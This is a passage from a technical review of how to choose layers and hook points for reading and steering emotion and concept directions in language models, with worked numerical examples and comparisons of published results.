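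The sweep covers only one architecture. Jeong took vectors from only the middle layer of the other models, so we can't tell whether another layer would have been better. Even in SmolLM2, the lowest point could be anywhere between layers 7 and 17.

The curve may not describe readability either, because these vectors have a neutral baseline and so include the shift that all emotions share. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length S and a separate part of length D, with the separate parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The average cosine is then S² / (S² + D²). The four measurements give these ratios:

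| Depth | Average cosine | S / D |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.960 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.357 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.407 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.930 | 3.6 |

The shared part is relatively large at both ends of the table, but it cancels when a classifier compares one emotion with another.

Classifiers trained at different depths show no comparable U-shaped pattern. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used about 400,000 Reddit-style posts that a Qwen model had labelled as neutral or as one of six emotions. They trained a separate classifier on the last token's activation at each of five depths. Random guessing among the seven labels would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

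| Depth | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Llama-3.2 3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Accuracy is already well above chance at 25 percent depth, the last layer is only about one point below the best, and the two models peak at different depths. These results don't support a universal U-shaped curve in how readable emotions are. However, the classifiers are small nonlinear neural networks, so they may succeed where a single direction would fail.

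The score at 0 percent is at chance because Zhang and Zhong's template ends every input with the same token, so before the first layer its activation is the same for every post. Hollowell instead averaged the embeddings of a story's words, which do carry emotional information, and got a valence correlation of 0.479.

### Uneven profiles in Qwen

Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *EMOTION2SKILL*, built emotion vectors to help an AI agent choose among stored procedures. They followed the Claude recipe with 27 emotions and had Qwen3-8B write 100 stories for each. To choose a layer, they took comments from the GoEmotions validation set and assigned each one to the emotion vector with the highest cosine similarity. An assignment counted as correct if it matched any of the comment's labels, so random guessing would score 8.2 percent.

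| Layer (of 36) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 15.8 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 30.5 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 35.1 |

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the search covered every second layer from 18 to 30, and layer 26 was best, at 39.4 percent. Both peaks lie about two-thirds of the way through the model, but only depths from roughly 45 to 78 percent were searched, so an earlier peak could not have been found.

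The dip at layer 20 may come from the scoring method rather than from the model losing information there and recovering it two layers later. No classifier was fitted to the comments, so the score depends on how their raw activations align with 27 fixed vectors. Any offset common to all comments favours some emotions over others, and this bias can change from layer to layer.

The Fisher ratio, which divides the variance between emotions by the variance within them, ranks the layers differently than accuracy does. It is 1.52 at layer 20 and 1.21 at layer 22, though accuracy is almost nine points higher at layer 22. Both measures peak at layer 24.

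In the older Qwen2.5 family, Khan and colleagues chose layer 14 of 24 (58 percent depth) for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and layer 18 of 36 (50 percent depth) for the 3-billion-parameter model.

### Opposite profiles in Gemma-4 and Apertus

Van der Ben and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the best depth differs between models. In Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the first principal component of the emotion vectors reaches similar peak correlations with human valence ratings, but at very different depths.

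In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, the correlation on its own stories stays at or below 0.04 from layer 2 to layer 16. It then climbs to 0.31 at layer 19 and 0.62 at layer 20, and peaks at 0.72 at layer 23. On Gemma's stories, the correlation rises slightly later, from 0.20 at layer 20 to 0.72 at layer 22, and peaks at 0.76 at layer 31.

Gemma-4-E4B, with 42 layers, does the reverse. On its own stories, the correlation rises unevenly from 0.40 at layer 1 to 0.83 at layer 16, then drops to 0.14 at layer 17 and never rises above 0.21 again. On Apertus's stories, it peaks at 0.79 at layer 13, is still 0.75 at layer 16, and falls to 0.13 at layer 17. Since the drop happens at the same layer with both sets of stories, the writing can't explain it.

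One layer probably didn't erase valence, though. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two layers arrange the emotions identically, even if one arrangement is rotated. In Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers and showed no break around the collapse. They conclude that the model preserves the valence information but not a consistent axis for it.

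A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the emotions have a variance of 1.1 along a valence axis and 1.0 along an unrelated axis at right angles to it. The first principal component is then valence. If the next layer swaps the two variances, the unrelated axis becomes the first component, and the correlation with valence falls from 1 to 0. The CKA between the two layers is

(1.1 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 1.0²) = 0.995

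Valence is as easy to read as before for anyone who looks along the second component.

In Apertus, the correlation on Gemma's stories drops from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.09 at layer 2, then barely changes for more than ten layers. Layer 2 may add a large component unrelated to valence that carries forward through the later layers, which would produce this pattern. A similar component hid valence in the raw embedding tables of the smaller Gemma 2 models until Hollowell removed it.

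The two profiles therefore show that the first principal component doesn't track valence at the same depth in every model. Valence may still be readable in the late layers of Gemma-4 and the early layers of Apertus. One way to test this is to compute a direction at each layer from half of the pleasant and unpleasant emotions, then check whether it separates pleasant from unpleasant in the other half.

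Even within one model, the best layer differs between concepts. On Gemma's own stories, the correlation for valence in Gemma-4-E4B falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.17 at layer 31, while the correlation for arousal rises from 0.17 to 0.41.

### Why studies name different depths

Studies that recommend different depths, such as the middle or two-thirds of the way through the model, have usually optimised different quantities. The table leaves out Claude because Sofroniew and colleagues did not choose their layer by comparing accuracy across layers.

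| Study and model | Chosen or best depth | What it optimises | Text and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong, SmolLM2 1.7B | 50% | Low average cosine | Generated stories, midpoint |
| Zhang and Zhong, Llama-3.2 3B | 50% | Accuracy of a trained classifier | Reddit-style posts, last token |
| Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B | 75% | Accuracy of a trained classifier | Reddit-style posts, last token |
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B | 58% and 50% | AUROC of cleaned vectors | Comments and dialogues, average over tokens |
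| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and 14B | 67% and 65% | Accuracy without a trained classifier | Vectors from stories, tested on comments |
| van der Ben and colleagues, Apertus-8B | 72% and 97% | Valence on the first component | Stories, average over tokens |
| van der Ben and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B | 31% and 38% | Valence on the first component | Stories, average over tokens |

The table also omits the range of 35 to 58 percent from *Shared Emotion Geometry*, whose average-cosine criterion is a poor guide to readability.

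The choice of text and token can also change which layer works best. A direction averaged over a whole story can draw on its emotional words, which the early layers already represent, while a direction taken at the final token works only after attention has moved information about the emotion to that token. These differences in method don't fully explain why the best depth varies, because Zhang and Zhong used one method on two models and found a different best depth in each.

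The best layer is often only slightly better than many others. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish ten emotion categories and found the highest accuracy at layer 11, with comparable results from layer 8 to layer 17. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three concepts in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. For any one model and concept, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. The paper read every model at about 44 percent depth, where AUROC was at most 0.006 below that of the best layer.

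On a plateau like this, chance may determine which layer scores highest. This could partly explain why *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the best reading layers at 29, 81 and 100 percent depth in three models, while the best steering layers fell in a narrower range.

### Rules for choosing a layer

The simplest rule is to fix a fraction of the depth in advance. It needs no labelled data and leaves no room to pick a flattering layer, which is why Hollowell adopted the two-thirds point from the Claude study before looking at any results. But the fraction may be wrong for a particular model. Applied to the valence correlations of van der Ben and colleagues, two common fractions give:

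| Model and stories | Half | Two-thirds | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, own stories | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma's stories | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus's stories | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, own stories | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Half depth misses the high correlations in both models, and two-thirds finds them only in Apertus.

Rounding the layer number can also matter. Two-thirds of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B is 17.33, so Hollowell used layer 17, where the base model's arousal correlation was 0.499. At layer 18 it was 0.656. This difference of 0.157 is almost as large as the gap of 0.168 between the 2- and 27-billion-parameter base models at their chosen layers. Hollowell proposes scoring arousal over a band of layers instead.

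The second rule is to choose the layer that scores best on examples not used to compute the direction. This adapts to the model, but a high score can come from surface features. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the best layer classified 63.6 percent of new texts correctly, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6 percent, so most of that accuracy was available without a language model.

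*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that classifier performance occasionally peaked in very early layers, but the classifiers from those layers did poorly on later ones. The paper suggests that these classifiers may have relied on cues such as sentence length. Poor transfer is weak evidence for this, because a genuine concept direction can also rotate between layers.

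Some researchers choose layers by how the direction develops. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that reporting the best layer from a sweep confuses where a concept is stored with where a classifier can most easily recover it, so it uses the layer where the concept direction settles. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that a late layer may only retain information added much earlier, and selects the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply. These rules suit studies of where a model builds a concept. If the goal is only to detect a concept such as fear, though, retained information is just as useful, and a direction can settle without being accurate.

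Averaging over neighbouring layers guards against isolated peaks. Khan and colleagues first averaged each emotion's AUROC over a layer and its two neighbours, separately for GoEmotions and for a dataset of emotional conversations. For each dataset, they then took the mean over seven emotions, A, and the 25th percentile, Q, which reflects the weaker emotions. The score of a layer was

S = 0.7 × (lower of the two A values) + 0.3 × (lower of the two Q values)

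A layer with means of 0.90 and 0.80 and 25th percentiles of 0.85 and 0.70 would score 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77. Because the score uses the lower value of each pair, good results on one dataset can't compensate for poor results on the other. Khan and colleagues chose the layers without using the sentiment labels from their later experiments, so the choice could not directly favour those results.

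Averaging results over consecutive tested layers can change which layer is chosen. In Qwen3-8B, the mean accuracy of three consecutive tested layers is 33.8 percent around layer 24 and 35.3 percent around layer 26, so the choice would be layer 26. The dip at layer 20 also disappears. In Gemma-4-E4B, averaging the valence correlations on the model's own stories moves the choice from layer 16 to layer 15, one layer further from the collapse.

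### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Whichever score a researcher uses to choose a layer, the winning score on that data is too high on average. Suppose a model has 36 layers, all with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and the researcher tests each on 400 texts. The standard error of one measured accuracy is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.024

or about 2.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of 36 measurements would on average lie 2.1 standard errors above the truth. The researcher would report about 65 percent, although no layer is better than 60. In practice the layers share the same texts and much of the same information, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

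The remedy is to divide the examples into three sets: one for computing the directions, one for choosing the layer and one for the reported score. Lin and colleagues did not use the GoEmotions test set to choose the layer, but the 37.2 percent for Qwen3-8B was measured on the validation set they used to choose layer 24, so it is probably slightly too high. *From Encoding to Generation* chose layer 11 by cross-validation on its training data, where the accuracy was 65.6 percent, and then measured 63.6 percent on new data. The drop is consistent with the expected bias, though sampling error alone could produce a difference of two points.

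*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* acknowledges a related problem. At each layer, it picked the best of several directions using the same data on which it reports AUROC. This inflates the AUROC values somewhat, but the comparison between layers remains reasonably fair because the paper did the same at every layer.

The bias grows with the number of layers, so it doesn't cancel when researchers compare models of different depths. With the same 400 texts and independent errors, choosing the best of 12 layers would inflate the accuracy by about 4.0 points, and choosing the best of 46 by about 5.4. The deeper model would appear about 1.4 points better even if the two were equally good.

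## Which layer to steer

The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the layer where adding its vector has the most effect. A concept is readable at a layer if activations there differ between texts with the concept and texts without it, and a reading score measures only this difference. Steering also requires later parts of the model to respond to the added vector, and that response has to reach the output.

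Steering can therefore fail at a readable layer in three ways. Later layers may never use the direction. The model may already have used it, if attention carried the information to other tokens several layers earlier and the residual stream only retains a copy. Or the layer may be so early that later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering toward happiness at one layer shifted the activations there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. However, the vector was a classifier's weights, which can steer poorly for other reasons. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that earlier steering leaves more layers to correct the change, but only as a hypothesis.

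A two-layer example shows why reading scores can't settle the matter. Let each activation have two numbers, and let the output depend only on the second. Neutral text gives (0, 0) after both layers. Fearful text gives (1, 0) after layer 1 and (3, 1) after layer 2. If unrelated variation is equally large at both layers, fear is easier to read after layer 2, where the averages are 3.2 apart instead of 1. The better layer to steer depends on where layer 2 gets the second number:

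- **Layer 2 copies it from the first number.** Adding (1, 0) after layer 1 raises the output by 1. A vector of the same length along the layer 2 direction, (0.95, 0.32), raises it by only 0.32.
- **Layer 2 copies a tenth of the first number and takes the rest from earlier words.** Adding (1, 0) after layer 1 now raises the output by 0.1, so layer 2 is the better choice.

The average activations are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to choose which layer to steer. The right layer depends on what layer 2 does with a change.

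*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* compared the best layer for reading emotions with the best layers for steering them in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. Emotion probes trained on sound or images worked best on text at the last layer. Steering toward joy there raised a separate classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper's reported 26-fold gap compares steering at four layers with steering at the last layer alone. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of the last layer, but with only 30 prompts, the 95 percent intervals overlap (−0.004 to 0.313 for layer 18 and −0.078 to 0.128 for the last layer).

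### Whether the output can read the concept

A score based on the model's own output might identify the layer to steer when reading scores from a trained classifier don't. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and vocabulary matrix to an intermediate activation as though no layers remained. We call the share of prompts for which the correct next word then gets the highest score direct accuracy. Corrected accuracy is the same share after a small trained network has adjusted the activation.

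If both accuracies are low, the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, and Billa expects no steering method to work. If only corrected accuracy is high, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, and adding a difference of means should fail. For questions about geography in Gemma 2 2B, for example, corrected accuracy reached 100 percent but direct accuracy only 28 percent. If direct accuracy is high, adding a difference of means should work.

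In one demonstration, Billa computed a direction from prompts whose answer is Paris and prompts whose answer is London, then added it to the London prompts. When the direction was added at layer 22 of Gemma's 26 layers, where direct accuracy was 20 percent, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, where direct accuracy was zero, did not change the continuation.

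The main test used 24 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers. Across five models, a family's best direct accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. Some of the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Answers | Best direct accuracy | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
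| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Part of the correlation comes from families that score near zero on both measures. Among families with direct accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The highest value, 0.93, came from the smallest of the five models, Qwen 1.5B, although Billa describes the weaker results as belonging to smaller models.

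The evidence against choosing a layer by classifier accuracy is clearer. A logistic-regression probe separated target from non-target prompts with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma, yet steering the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer gave a rise of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe's accuracy also counts against Billa's description of the unaligned concepts as nonlinearly encoded, since a linear classifier could detect them.

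Choosing the layer by direct accuracy worked well in five broader families, including arithmetic and geography. It achieved at least 99 percent of the best possible effect in all five, provided that Billa excluded the final layer. When the final layer was included, this method led to steering that layer for geography, which achieved 0.1 percent. Always steering the second-to-last layer came close to direct accuracy, with at least 99 percent in three families, 92 percent in arithmetic and 79 percent in geography.

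A vector can also steer a model at layers far earlier than those where the logit lens works. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a word's opposite. It computed them by subtracting activations on prompts without worked examples from activations on prompts with them. The vectors steered best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could read the answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens failed at every layer, and the reverse happened in three. The two-layer example shows how steering can work where the lens fails. After layer 1, the second number is zero, so the logit lens detects no fear, but steering there works well if layer 2 copies the first number.

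Billa's vectors represent an answer, which the final matrix can turn directly into a word, while Nadaf's represent an instruction, which later layers have to carry out. An emotion vector is probably closer to an instruction, since the words that express fear vary from sentence to sentence. Low direct accuracy is therefore a weak reason to reject a layer for steering emotions.

### Agreement at the end of the prompt

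*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether directional agreement, the average cosine between difference vectors, is a better signal. Rank-1 steering means adding a single vector at a single layer. For each of 20 concepts, such as humour, flattery and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions. Combining each instruction pair with each question gave 500 difference vectors per concept at every layer.

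They measured agreement at the last token of the prompt. They built the steering vector from activations averaged over the reply, because that version steered better. High agreement at the end of the prompt suggests that the model already represents the instruction consistently, whatever the question. Steering was more likely to produce the concept at layers with high agreement.

Robertson and colleagues measured the practical benefit with an optimiser that tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for both the concept and coherence, and the optimiser maximised the average of the two. It took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95 percent of the best score found when it could use any layer, and 8.2 when it could use only the 15 layers with the highest agreement, which they report as a saving of 39.8 percent. The best score changed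 by only 0.16 points on average.

The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, agreement was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. Robertson and colleagues found that such failures mostly occurred when agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement over the reply varied differently across layers. Also searching the top 15 layers from the reply halved the failures.

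Trying a fixed range of layers might have saved as much searching as choosing layers by agreement. The 15 layers with the highest agreement included the best one in 75 percent of combinations, compared with about a third for 15 random layers. But layers 11 to 25 in Gemma 2 2B, 28 to 42 in Gemma 3 27B and 24 to 38 in Llama 3.3 70B include the best layer in 53 of the 60 combinations, or 88 percent, according to the published best settings. These ranges were chosen with the results already known, which favours them, and the settings come from several ways of building the vector. Still, the main comparison was with a search over all layers, so it doesn't show how much agreement adds to the advice to start near the middle.

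### Where the direction stops changing

Another proposed signal is the depth at which the concept direction settles. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy from seven base models and their instruct versions. At every layer of all 14 models, Xu computed a vector, steered with it and had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance. Xu chose the layer with the highest combined score on 100 development prompts, then tested the instruct models on 300 other prompts. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, steering raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while asking for an analogy instead gave 4.54.

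Xu also compared the direction at each layer with the direction at the next. It changes quickly at first, then becomes stable, and Xu writes that the best steering layers consistently fall near this transition. The paper's own table of layers doesn't support that. In every model the best layer comes before the transition, by 3 to 25 layers:

| Instruct model | Layers | Best for steering | Direction settles |
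|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 16 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 24 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 25 | 46 |

Steering before the direction settles makes sense if the remaining layers are still turning the concept into a plan for the answer. Once the direction is stable, they may only pass it along. A smaller test in the same paper, covering only layers 28 to 41 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, shows how the settling rule could mislead. Layer 29 came out best in that range, with three analogy words in the output compared with at most two at the other layers, but the full sweep selected layer 18.

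No layer gave a useful result in the three Gemma 2 base models. Xu could compute a direction, but the best scores were only 1.36 to 1.88, and Xu describes the direction as present but inert. Base models follow instructions poorly, which lowers the score whatever the vector does. Word probabilities are stronger evidence, and steering shifted them at most a fifth as much in the 9B base model as in the instruct version.

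*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much a prompt asking for a trait changes what each layer adds. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the steering layer chosen by an earlier study was either the last layer with a large change or the one after it. This too suggests steering where the model finishes building the concept, though the comparison was with layers already known to work.

### When the best layer depends on the input

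All these methods choose one layer per concept. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) use a toy model with four inputs, A to D, to prove that the best layer can differ between inputs. Each activation has two numbers. Layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero and changes nothing else.

Each steering vector is the mean of the positive examples minus the mean of the negative examples. Half of the positive examples are A and half are B, while three-quarters of the negative examples are C and one-quarter are D. At layer 1, the steering vector is (1, −8) − (0, −2) = (1, −6). At layer 2, it is (1, 8) − (0, 4) = (1, 4).

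If the activation after layer 2 is (a, b), the behaviour score simplifies to

score = 2a − 1 + g(b)

where g is a valley. It falls from 0 at b = 0 to −3 at b = 4, stays there until b = 12, then climbs back to 0 at b = 16 and reaches 3 at b = 20.

| Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Unsteered score | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −32) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
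| B | (1, 16) | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| C | (0, −8) | (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| D | (0, 16) | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For input A, steering at layer 1 gives (2, −38). Layer 2 turns this into (2, 0), so the score is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), which is at the bottom of the valley, so the score is 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. For input B, steering at layer 1 lowers the second number from 16 to 10, which is inside the valley. Steering at layer 2 instead raises it to 20, which is past the valley's far side.

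For every input, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. Averaged over the four inputs, the score is 0 without steering and 0.5 with steering at layer 1. Steering at layer 2 raises the average to 2, and using the best layer for each input raises it to 3.5. The example relies on the valley and shows only that such cases can exist.

Gadgil and colleagues tested steering on 13 behaviours with multiple-choice questions. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the intended answer as steering strength increases. Using the best layer for each question instead of one fixed layer per behaviour raised steerability by an average of 55 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86 percent in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These figures are upper bounds on the gain from choosing a layer for each question, because finding the best one requires testing every layer on that question.

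A small network trained to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt gives a usable method. With difference-of-means vectors, it raised steerability from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama (19 percent) and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen (12 percent), roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The gain was much larger in Qwen3-32B, from 0.229 to 0.985, where the fixed layer moved the answer in the intended direction on only 52 percent of questions.

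The predictor needs a sweep for every training question. With 400 questions, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, that is 76,800 steered runs per behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues say their method adds little computation because choosing a fixed layer also requires a sweep, but that sweep can be done on far fewer questions.

### Whether a sweep is still needed

The four studies agree that no single layer suits every model and concept. They disagree about depth, and Gemma 2 2B, which appears in three of them, shows by how much:

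| Study | What the vector adds | Best layers (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Billa | A one-word answer | 22 to 24 |
| Robertson and colleagues | A trait or theme throughout a reply | 14 to 17 for 14 of 20 concepts |
| Xu | Explanation by analogy | 9 |

Billa used the base model, the other studies used the instruct model, and each study scored the output differently. The kind of concept could still plausibly explain the spread in their results. A vector for "Paris" can act directly on the final word scores, while a vector for humour must be added early enough for later layers to turn it into jokes that fit the question. For emotions, the middle layers are therefore a better place to start than the last quarter.

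None of the four methods removes the need for steering tests for concepts of this kind. Billa's method comes closest because it ranks the layers without steering, but the evidence for it is limited to one-word answers, and someone still has to choose the steering strength. Robertson and colleagues use agreement to shorten the search, Gadgil and colleagues train their predictor on a larger search, and Xu relied on the sweep for every reported result. Reading accuracy can't replace steering tests either. Where accuracy is about the same across many layers, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, even a perfect link between reading and steering would leave many candidate layers.

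A reasonable way to choose a layer is to test every few middle layers at several steering strengths and score the outputs for both the concept and coherence. Several strengths are needed because a layer that looks useless at one may work at another.

### Several layers at once

Steering several layers makes the choice of any one layer less important. In *Stories in Space*, the happiness shift vanished when the researchers steered one layer but lasted to the output when they steered a range of layers. Each addition can restore what the previous layers removed.

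Comparisons between steering one layer and steering several are often unfair, because steering more layers usually makes a larger total change. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding similar vectors at four layers can amount to adding one of them at four times the strength. The joy experiment in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* added a vector 12 percent as long as the activation at each steered layer, whether there was one such layer or four. The rise from 0.15 to 0.55 may therefore be due to greater strength as much as to better placement.

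*PIVOT* (2026), which steers a model toward different teaching moves, compared steering at 12 layers (every second one from 6 to 28) with steering at layer 20 alone. To control for total steering strength, it lengthened the single vector to match the combined length of the twelve. Steering at 12 layers worked better for every teaching move. However, the early layers mattered most, so layer 20 may have been a weak choice. Adding one large vector may also damage the text in a way that adding twelve smaller ones doesn't.

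Steering more layers can also reduce steerability. Gadgil and colleagues steered the layers their predictor ranked highest, using difference-of-means vectors. On multiple-choice questions, going from one layer to two raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen, but adding a third lowered it slightly in both. With vectors that a network tailored to each input, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability in Llama, from 2.363 to 1.192. On open-ended questions, two or three layers usually worked better than one.

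This may be because steering the first layer changes the activations at the next, so a vector computed from the unsteered model may no longer fit them. *TopoSteer* (2026) therefore also tests a sequential procedure that steers one layer, runs the examples through the steered model, and recomputes the vectors and layer scores before choosing the next layer. This takes one extraction pass for each steered layer instead of one in total.

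Finding the best set of layers by trial is rarely practical. A 32-layer model has 32 single layers but 35,960 sets of four, and each set can be steered at different strengths. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a network to choose which layers to steer, and how many, for each input, but doesn't establish that this beats the simpler method of steering a fixed number of top-ranked layers.

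## Where the hook sits and which token is read

A layer has several points where a hook can record activations, and each point has a separate activation for every token. Two researchers who both take a fear direction "from layer 12" may therefore have recorded different quantities at different tokens.

### Five recording points in one layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, write an ordinary layer as two additions. If x is the residual stream entering the layer, then

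x_mid = x + attention(norm(x))

x_out = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))

Here norm is a normalisation step that rescales the copy of the stream going into each part and leaves the stream itself unchanged. A hook can record five of the quantities in the equations. The table gives the name of each in TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing activations, and an invented difference of means between frightened and neutral texts at that point.

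| Recording point | Name | What it contains | Fear minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | hook_resid_pre | Everything earlier layers added | (3, 0) |
| Attention output | hook_attn_out | What this layer's attention adds | (0, 1) |
| Stream after attention | hook_resid_mid | The two rows above, summed | (3, 1) |
| MLP output | hook_mlp_out | What this layer's MLP adds | (−1, 1) |
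| Stream after the MLP | hook_resid_post | The two rows above, summed | (2, 2) |

Averaging and subtracting preserve sums, so the mean differences add up just as the activations do. A direction taken from the residual stream therefore includes everything added so far, while one taken from a single component's output includes only what that component adds.

The two directions can be unrelated. In the example, the MLP's direction (−1, 1) is at right angles to the stream's direction (2, 2). If someone computed a fear direction from the MLP output and projected the outgoing stream onto it, they would find no difference between frightened and neutral texts, although the stream clearly separates them. In the stream just before the MLP, frightened texts would score lower than neutral ones, because (−1, 1) has a cosine of −0.45 with the stream's direction there, (3, 1).

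To find where a stream direction comes from, we can project each part's output onto it. Scaled to length 1, (2, 2) becomes (0.71, 0.71). The incoming stream contributes 3 × 0.71 = 2.12 along this direction, attention contributes 0.71 and the MLP contributes nothing. These add up to 2.83, the length of (2, 2).

The residual stream is the natural choice for detecting a concept or steering with it, since every later layer takes its input from the stream. The outputs of individual components, such as attention and MLP blocks, are better for finding which layer adds a concept, because a direction found in the stream at layer 20 may consist mostly of what layer 10 added.

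For steering, the hook point also determines which parts of the layer the added vector affects. A vector added before the layer affects both its attention and its MLP, one added after attention affects only the MLP, and one added at the end affects neither. Adding a vector to the attention output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just after attention, because the model adds the attention output to the stream.

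Hook names don't always show what a hook records. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the guide to the library's newer interface, lists a single hook, attn.hook_out, as the equivalent of both hook_attn_out and hook_resid_mid. Those two hooks record different values, (0, 1) and (3, 1) in the example, so attn.hook_out can't be equivalent to both. A researcher can check which one it matches by adding its recorded values to the stream before the layer and running the sum through the rest of the layer. If the hook records the attention output, the result equals the stream after the layer.

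### Two points in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*

Wang and colleagues recorded the stream at two of these points, after attention and after the MLP, in the instruct version of Llama-3.2 3B. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They instructed Llama to respond to each of the 480 events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust, and recorded the stream at the last token of the prompt. From each recording, they subtracted the event's average over the six emotions to remove the effect of the event. Averaging the results over all events gave one direction per emotion, layer and recording point.

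Both sets of directions come from the running sum, although the paper describes them as coming from the attention and MLP sublayers. The "attention" direction at layer 15 therefore also includes what all the earlier MLPs added. In the invented example, the two directions would be (3, 1) and (2, 2), with a cosine of 0.89.

The two sets had different uses. To rank attention heads, the units that make up the attention part, Wang and colleagues set one head's output to zero and measured how far the projection on the after-attention direction fell. They used the after-MLP directions for steering. At each layer from 11 to 20 they replaced the activation h of the last token in the user's message with

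h + 8 × RMS(h) × v

where v has length 1 and RMS(h) is the root mean square of the activation's entries. With 3,072 entries, RMS(h) is the activation's length divided by √3,072 = 55.4, so each added vector was about 14 percent as long as the activation. On new events, this produced the intended emotion in 91.22 percent of replies without any instruction. Instructing the model directly worked in 98.96 percent.

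The same experiment shows how much can change between neighbouring recording points. The six prompts for an event end in the same token, so before the first layer every difference vector is exactly zero. After the first layer, a linear classifier separated the emotions perfectly. Only attention could have introduced the difference, most likely from the emotion word in the instruction. A perfect score this early is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents emotional expression.

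### The off-by-one trap

Many researchers load open models with the transformers library from the company Hugging Face, which can return the stream after every layer in a list called hidden_states. The list has one more entry than the model has layers. In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on the company's forum, a user gets 13 entries from the 12-layer GPT-2. Entry 0 is the embedding, so with layers numbered from 0, the output of layer N is entry N + 1:

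hook_resid_post at layer N = hidden_states[N + 1]

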